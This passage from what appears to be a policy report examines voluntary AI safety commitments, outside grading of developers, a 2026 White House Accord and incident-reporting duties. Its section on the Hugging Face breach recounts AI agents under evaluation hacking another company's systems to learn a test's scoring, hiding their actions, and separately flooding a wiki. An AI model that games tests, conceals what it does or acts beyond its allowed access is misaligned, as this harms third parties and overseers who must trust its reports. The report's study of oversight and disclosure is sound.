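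This would work only if buyers can tell a good report from a poor one, and many participants do not want to be ranked. They told the OECD that ranking could penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The objection has some force while nobody verifies the answers, because a company that honestly leaves a box empty would rank below one that ticks it falsely. But without comparison, a careful company gets little credit for its extra work, and companies with weak practices have a reason to prefer that. Participants cannot prevent comparison anyway, because the reports are public. Researchers could grade them answer by answer, as Mündges and Park did with the platforms' reports on disinformation.

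## Promises by AI developers to governments since 2023

Many of the developers that answer the Hiroshima questionnaire have also made promises directly to governments: to the Biden administration in 2023, to the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the Trump administration in September 2026. Nobody was assigned to check the first two sets of promises. Under the third, each company hires its own auditor.

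| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes (now listed as SpaceX) |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
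| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | Yes | No |

### Eight commitments in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies promised to red-team their models, with outsiders taking part, and to share what they learned about dangers with governments and with each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish each model's abilities, limits and safety evaluations. The two remaining commitments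 were to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) applied its model-specific promises only to models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4. A company slightly behind OpenAI could therefore have launched its best model ever without running any of the promised tests. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

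The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for third-party oversight but did not name anyone to audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a temporary "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place.

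### Evidence that 16 companies kept their word

No official was checking whether companies kept these commitments, so university researchers tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, it turns one commitment into four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

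The researchers then scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements in all. They accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

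The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators, on cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of the 48 available points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

### What a zero means

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have taken precautions. Suppose one developer keeps its model weights on isolated machines, lets only 12 employees access them and publishes nothing about it, while another leaves its weights on a shared drive. Both score zero. A third company that describes its precautions convincingly on its website scores a point, although nobody has visited to check whether the description is accurate.

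Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A developer also has good reason not to publish details of how it guards its weights, because they could help thieves. Some of the 16 build mainly on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The 17% is therefore poor evidence that security was bad, though it is much better evidence that the public could not tell whether it was.

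Security concerns do not justify every gap in reporting, however, because a developer can state that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how the programme works.

The top six companies in the table all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, days after the first commitments. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is frontier AI's closest equivalent to the chemical industry's trade associations, but unlike the American chemical association, it does not require its members to undergo audits. The members' high scores are weak evidence that membership improves conduct, because these companies are also among the largest in the group and all signed in the first round. Joining probably also earned them points directly, since two of the 30 indicators concern belonging to a forum for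 sharing information.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

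These scores are now history. They describe documents from 2024 about models that the leading developers have since replaced several times.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower and easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

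The deadline had some force even without an inspector, because a missing document is easy to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last weeks before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and published its finished version in August 2025. By that August, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework.

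Two signatories that build leading models in their regions still had not published full frameworks well over a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai had no published framework and called on Mistral to publish a full one.

The Seoul commitments produced documents that outsiders can read and compare, which the 2023 commitments mostly did not. But each company wrote its own limits and judged whether it had reached them. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

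### Why developers weakened their promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the developers that published on time. According to the institute, all four have since weakened or dropped their most demanding pledges, which were to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. At least one of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Developers mainly cite competition as the reason for qualifying their safety commitments. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind has presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers adopted them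 too. Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version in 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

This is a serious argument, and it is the chemical industry's free-rider problem with higher stakes. If one laboratory pauses for six months while its competitors release equally dangerous models, the public may be no safer. But these companies had competitors when they made the promise, and the Seoul text made no exception for what rivals did. They made the change as their models approached the limits, when keeping the promise would have started to hold them back.

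California's requirement that large developers follow the frameworks they publish may have contributed, because it added a legal risk to the commercial risk of promising unconditionally to stop. LinkedIn gave a similar reason when it dropped some of its promises on disinformation before auditors could examine them.

As a replacement, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their conditions are demanding, since well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The institute points out that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

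Anthropic's new framework also shows that a company can disclose more while weakening its promises to act. It dropped its promise to pause unilaterally but added regular public risk reports, and the institute credits it with commitments to third-party audits. Readers may now learn more about Anthropic's models but have less assurance that the company would act if it found serious risks.

### Whether outside grades raise disclosure

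Several groups grade AI companies on public evidence, partly in the hope that a low mark will embarrass them into publishing more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the longest-running attempt to measure openness itself. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Wang and colleagues adapted its method.

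Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the rise came from the researchers asking companies to submit information for the second edition. In response, the companies disclosed facts that had not been public on an average of nearly 17 indicators each. This is some of the best evidence that outside grading can get companies to disclose more, at least when the grader asks specific questions and companies know that their rivals are answering them too.

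The gain did not last, and the average fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition used rewritten indicators and a different group of companies, so part of the drop reflects a stricter assessment, though nobody can say exactly how much. But if the earlier grades had established a habit of openness, the scores should have held up better.

The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as disclosure. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it is not neutral. For the fourth edition (Summer 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and averaged their grades. Each expert's grades are confidential.

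| Developer | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety framework, Summer 2026 | Information sharing, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F | F | D- |

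Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one got a higher grade, three kept the same grade and four got a lower one. If grading steadily improved behaviour, one would expect more grades to rise than fall. However, the editions were only half a year apart, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that were likely to lower some grades.

Every company except Meta received a higher grade for information sharing than overall, and Meta's two grades were equal. This suggests that, in the reviewers' judgment, companies find it easier to tell people about safety than to achieve it. The institute goes further and calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

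The information-sharing grade also has weaknesses. It reflects whether a company files a Hiroshima report, which can contain very little. It also reflects whether the company answers the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer could disagree with that statement and still be entirely open about its models.

The survey's 34 questions bring out new information on matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing before release. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest overall grades. Answering may have helped their grades, or the more careful companies may have been more willing to answer. The four that did not answer include the three that failed, so a voluntary survey is least likely to get answers from the companies readers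 most need to hear from.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The pressure behind the voluntary safety pact between Trump and AI CEOs resembles that on chemical companies in the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

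Trump posted the text on his social media platform, Truth Social, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking into other systems.
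2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and sees that problems are fixed.

This is more concrete than the 2023 commitments because it gives specific people specific jobs. The board committee could matter most, because a director who has read an unfavourable audit will find it hard to claim later that nobody warned the company.

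*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, however, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards.

The Accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

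| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

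The order is slightly odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will presumably use. The wording on board meetings is softer than the rest, since companies need only "aim" to hold one. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before its auditor examines anything.

### What the auditors may see

None of the four layers gives an auditor a right to see particular models, logs or staff. Each company will presumably settle access in its contract with the firm it hires. The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out these omissions in *Schellman CEO*, but runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules.

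The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer has a system that perfectly logs every action its agents take for customers, the auditor can truthfully give that system a good report. If the developer keeps no such log for the agents in its own research, where a dangerous model would appear first, the audit may not cover that gap at all. The chemical industry's outside audits had a similar weakness, since they checked management systems rather than emissions.

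Auditors report to the board committee. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, even though the signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence. Companies have agreed to announce only one item on the list of deadlines, the roadmap due on 31 December.

Government officials may learn more than the public does. The Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The White House's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold,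 *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force's 120 days end in February 2027, shortly after the last of the companies' deadlines.

A company may still choose to publish its audit. To pass the test for meaningful safety information, the published audit would need to show which models and controls the auditor did and did not examine, and what problems it found. Announcing only that the company has hired an auditor would not be enough.

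## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the duty to report

In July 2026, two months before the White House Accord, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public could have learned of the breach through several reporting channels. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, it filed a Hiroshima report that quarter, and California's law on safety incidents had been in force since January. But the public heard first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI's announcements, and later from outside investigators.

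### Who spoke, and why

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, and that the company did not know which model was responsible. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) announced this the day after.

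Other AI executives then pressed OpenAI for details, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It published the report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, published their own investigation the same day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists what others found afterwards.

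| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Duty or pressure | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to 5 July | Nobody in public | None that made OpenAI speak | Nothing yet. Inside OpenAI, a team saw warning signs in late May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff opened a security incident on 5 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Cited no duty; advised users to change their access tokens | An AI system had broken in |
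| 21 July | OpenAI | The victim had gone public and to law enforcement | The models were OpenAI's, and one was unreleased |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Demands for more detail | The models had also used four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | No known duty | A detailed technical account of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | Continuing demands for detail | The events leading to the breach had begun in May |
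| 26 August | OpenAI | Its promise to publish a report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI had asked them to investigate | About 700 AI agents had joined the attack, and why |
| 25 September | Researchers at Parse, a start-up | None | A reconstruction of the agents' activity |
| Later | The New York Times | None | Two employees had warned executives about security months earlier, and the executives had ignored them |

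None of these statements clearly resulted from a legal duty to inform the public. The first comes closest, because California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. But Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer data when it made that statement.

OpenAI deserves some credit for going public within a day of finding the link. But Hugging Face had already brought in forensic specialists and law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky. We can't know what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

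A separate incident suggests that OpenAI might have waited to report the breach. On 4 September, researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

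OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, and had already disclosed similar examples. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it harmed another company. The distinction is real, but a company that makes it for itself can decide which events the public hears about.

### What OpenAI left out

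OpenAI's August account does well on most of the test for meaningful safety information. It contains dates and unfavourable facts, and outsiders had examined some of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that after the 27 June alert, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

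In the technical report published that day, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. In the summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have triggered", which comes closer to admitting fault.

The account's main weakness is that it came late. The public learned of the first warning signs about three months after OpenAI's staff saw them and more than six weeks after the attack. Even a vague warning in June could have helped Hugging Face.

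On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the answers to a test. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A developer that relied on OpenAI's first explanation might have hidden its test answers more carefully, which would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

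OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They verified how the models had behaved, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Mission Local says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini says it covered 7 to 13 July. METR says its transcripts focused on that last week, which may explain the difference. Neither period includes May, so nobody independent checked OpenAI's account of the earliest warnings.

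Forlini also points out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. How worrying the breach was depends partly on whether the agents ignored an instruction to stay within the test or had instructions that stressed success and set no limits.

Anything about the breach in OpenAI's new Hiroshima report came too late to alert the public, because the OECD published the report on 2 October, more than five weeks after OpenAI's technical report. The OECD's entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, is in a separate database that draws on news coverage, not on reports from developers.

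### California's threshold

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under the state's frontier AI law.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

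KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly and exclude the evaluation, because it was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. Their reading fits the wording better. They thought the catastrophe condition would be the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

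They also wrote in July that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had, which strengthens the argument that the breach involved deception. But the official had given the state's view 16 days before that evidence came out. A developer only has to report an incident once it knows that the incident involved deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, although one purpose of a report is to help officials find this out.

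A report under this law would have given the public very little information anyway. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the report is confidential. OpenAI's voluntary public announcement on 21 July contained more than the form requires.

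The last item on the form shows that the law applies to models a company uses only internally. Developers must submit summaries of the risks from such models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the law from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties tied to risk assessments can encourage companies to assess less, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

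OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models the company has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, where they might get around oversight. It defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, so the breach seems to fall within the risks it describes. But it commits OpenAI to report an incident only when a law requires it, and otherwise the company considers whether to tell anyone. OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its separate Preparedness Framework, which may make them harder for the state to enforce.

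OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill that would have required yearly outside audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach, but that is hard to verify because the bill never took effect. OpenAI has since called for updates to the weaker law that passed. In August, the chair of the legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with that law.

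The warning signs in May are the strongest reason to lower the threshold. Safety specialists use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

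Wei and Heim also found that one system rarely works both for learning from accidents and for punishing those responsible, because people are less willing to report voluntarily when they expect a fine. An engineer who noticed something odd in May might tell a confidential safety programme but not an office that could penalise the company. But after a breach like this one, the public has an interest in knowing who was at fault. California may therefore need two channels, and lowering the threshold for the existing one might not be enough.

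Several American authorities have used investigations instead. California's attorney general opened one into the breach, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. These powers can force a company to disclose information it would prefer to keep private, but officials used them only after the breach was public.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a developer places a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the duty may not have covered it.

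GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part in the breach and copied some private data from Hugging Face. If Sol was already on the European market at the time, OpenAI may have had to report Sol's role. Oddly, it would then have had no duty to report the role of the more capable model, which did more damage.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice in full. It explained its silence about the wiki by saying that neither it nor the AI field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard.

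Even a complete report to the AI Office would not necessarily reach the public. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* cites a comparison in which CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, found that 80% of the questions in the Hiroshima questionnaire relate to EU requirements. A company may therefore have to give regulators information that it can leave out of its public Hiroshima report on the same subject.

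### Eleven months without a safeguard

On 14 August, in the middle of the Hugging Face affair, Anthropic disclosed a failure that no outsider appears to have noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The fault also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges.

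Anthropic used one of its models to search the old conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety testing. They found no clear misuse, but a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

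Anthropic disclosed the failure in a risk report covering the period to 15 July. It had promised regular public risk reports when it replaced its safety framework earlier in the year, so the obligation most likely came from its own policy. No known law required it to publish this failure. Anthropic closed the gap in April, so it presumably knew about it by then, about four months before it told the public.

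The report also corrected the previous one. In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as "very low". It now rates the risk at that time as "low" and acknowledges that it had not considered the contractor platforms. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. Such a statement is more credible because a company has little to gain from publishing it.

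This case is a better test of voluntary reporting than the Hugging Face breach because no victim could report it first. A counter-account built from newspapers and court records could not have included the missing filters. But Anthropic had found no clear misuse, which made the failure less embarrassing to disclose. AI developers were also under unusual scrutiny that month, so it is hard to know whether the company would have been as candid under less scrutiny.

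The report also had gaps. Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The review called the draft largely faithful but criticised the company for removing an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic published the criticism without restoring the incident. The review was not an independent check, because Anthropic used its own model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

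Anthropic hoped that other developers would look for the same fault in their own systems. That would be useful even four months late, but The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. One reason for such reluctance, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that companies that disclose more under a mostly voluntary system also attract more scrutiny.

### Thin documents under a binding law

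A legal duty can get companies to publish without producing useful information. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on a search for these summaries.

The lab found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing. It graded 38 of them, and most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Only one came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the breach.

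Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's documents. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them differently, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed important differences within a family.

The missing details often made the information developers did disclose much less useful. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but did not say which version. The archive changes over time, so a newspaper that wants to know whether a model trained on its articles needs to know which version to search. Under the official template, developers are also supposed to list the websites their own software collected data from, but no developer named them.

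Some of the wording was too cautious to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had used the method for the model in question.

The lab's count is preliminary and partly depends on how it reads the law. For example, if Sol is only a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need a second summary. The lab also judged the documents before regulators had time to demand corrections, so the grades show what developers published when enforcement was just beginning. Later versions may be better if the AI Office rejects the weakest documents.

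## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for AI

The eight cases, from the OECD Guidelines of 1976 to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, differ most in who checks what companies report.

| Case | Who takes part | What it asks for | Who checks the content | Who can complain | What silence costs | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines | Multinationals in or from adhering countries | Due diligence and responsible conduct | Contact points, one complaint at a time | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Usually little; lost trade support in a few countries | Unfavourable findings, often years late |
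| UN Global Compact | More than 23,000 companies that chose to join | A yearly questionnaire | Nobody | Outsiders, in confidence | Removal from the list | Policies and programmes, few failures |
| GRI reports | Mostly large companies | Social and environmental indicators | Assurers the company pays, if any | No complaint office | Nothing, unless a law applies | Clear accounts of 10% of known harmful events in one sample |
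| Responsible Care | Members of chemical associations | Safety and environmental management | Auditors of management systems | No complaint office | Expulsion, rarely used | Little, until researchers used a compulsory emissions register |
| EU disinformation code | Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and others | Regular answers and figures | Yearly auditors since July 2025 | No complaint office in the code | Nothing under the code, but the law still applies | Many gaps, and figures outsiders cannot check |
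| Hiroshima reports | 35 organisations in 2026 | Answers about methods | Nobody | No complaint office | Removal for participants, nothing for the rest | General descriptions and a few revealing blanks |
| Promises to governments | 6 to 20 developers at a time | Tests, safety frameworks and, since 2026, audits | Nobody before 2026; now auditors the company hires | No complaint office | Low grades from outside groups | Frameworks that outsiders can compare |
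| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Reports of incidents above a legal threshold | METR and Redwood, on limited terms | Attorneys general can investigate | Little while nobody knows of the incident | Warning signs, about three months late |

In most of these cases somebody checks that a report exists, but few people check whether it is true. The unfavourable facts usually came from outside sources, including complainants, newspapers, a public emissions register and a hacked company. Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months is the clearest exception.

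### When silence looks bad

Economic theory gives more reason for hope. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal almost everything they know even if no law requires it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that this happens only if companies can prove their claims cheaply and readers assume the worst about those that stay silent.

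Suppose ten AI developers have safety scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Outsiders cannot see the scores of silent developers, so they assume each one has the average score of the silent group. If all ten stay silent, outsiders assume each has a score of 50, so the five with higher scores do better by disclosing. The other five then have an average of 25, so the developers with 35 and 45 disclose as well. This continues until only the developer with 5 is silent. It gains nothing by disclosing, because outsiders have already worked out its score.

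Now suppose that disclosure takes staff time, creates legal risk and helps rivals, and that these drawbacks together are equivalent to losing 12 points. A developer discloses only if its score minus 12 is higher than the credit it would get for silence.

| Round | Credit for silence if disclosure is free | Scores then disclosed | Credit for silence if disclosure costs 12 | Scores then disclosed |
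|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 50 | 65, 75, 85, 95 |
| 2 | 25 | 35, 45 | 30 | 45, 55 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 15 | None |
| 5 | 5 | None | | |

When disclosing takes 12 points from a developer, the three lowest-scoring developers stay silent. The one with 25 points would keep only 13 if it disclosed, but it gets credit for 15 if it says nothing. Outsiders can work out that all three scored poorly, but not which is the worst.

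If developers can't prove their scores, the pressure to disclose disappears. A developer that scored 5 can claim 95 as easily as one that scored 95, so outsiders learn nothing from the claims and credit everyone with 50. The pressure on weak developers also disappears if outsiders draw no conclusion from silence. If they credit every silent developer with 50, the top five still disclose, but the other five have no reason to and get, on average, twice the credit they deserve.

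Real readers do partly ignore silence. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, one player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess any hidden number. The first player could not lie but earned more if the guess was high. These players almost always revealed the highest numbers and sometimes hid the middling ones. Hiding the middling numbers raised their earnings because the guessers were not suspicious enough. The guesses improved when the guessers repeatedly learned the true number right after each guess.

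Customers of AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback, because a missing test result may never become public. Regulators and journalists are probably more suspicious than players in a laboratory experiment. An article on VoxEU, a website for economists, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

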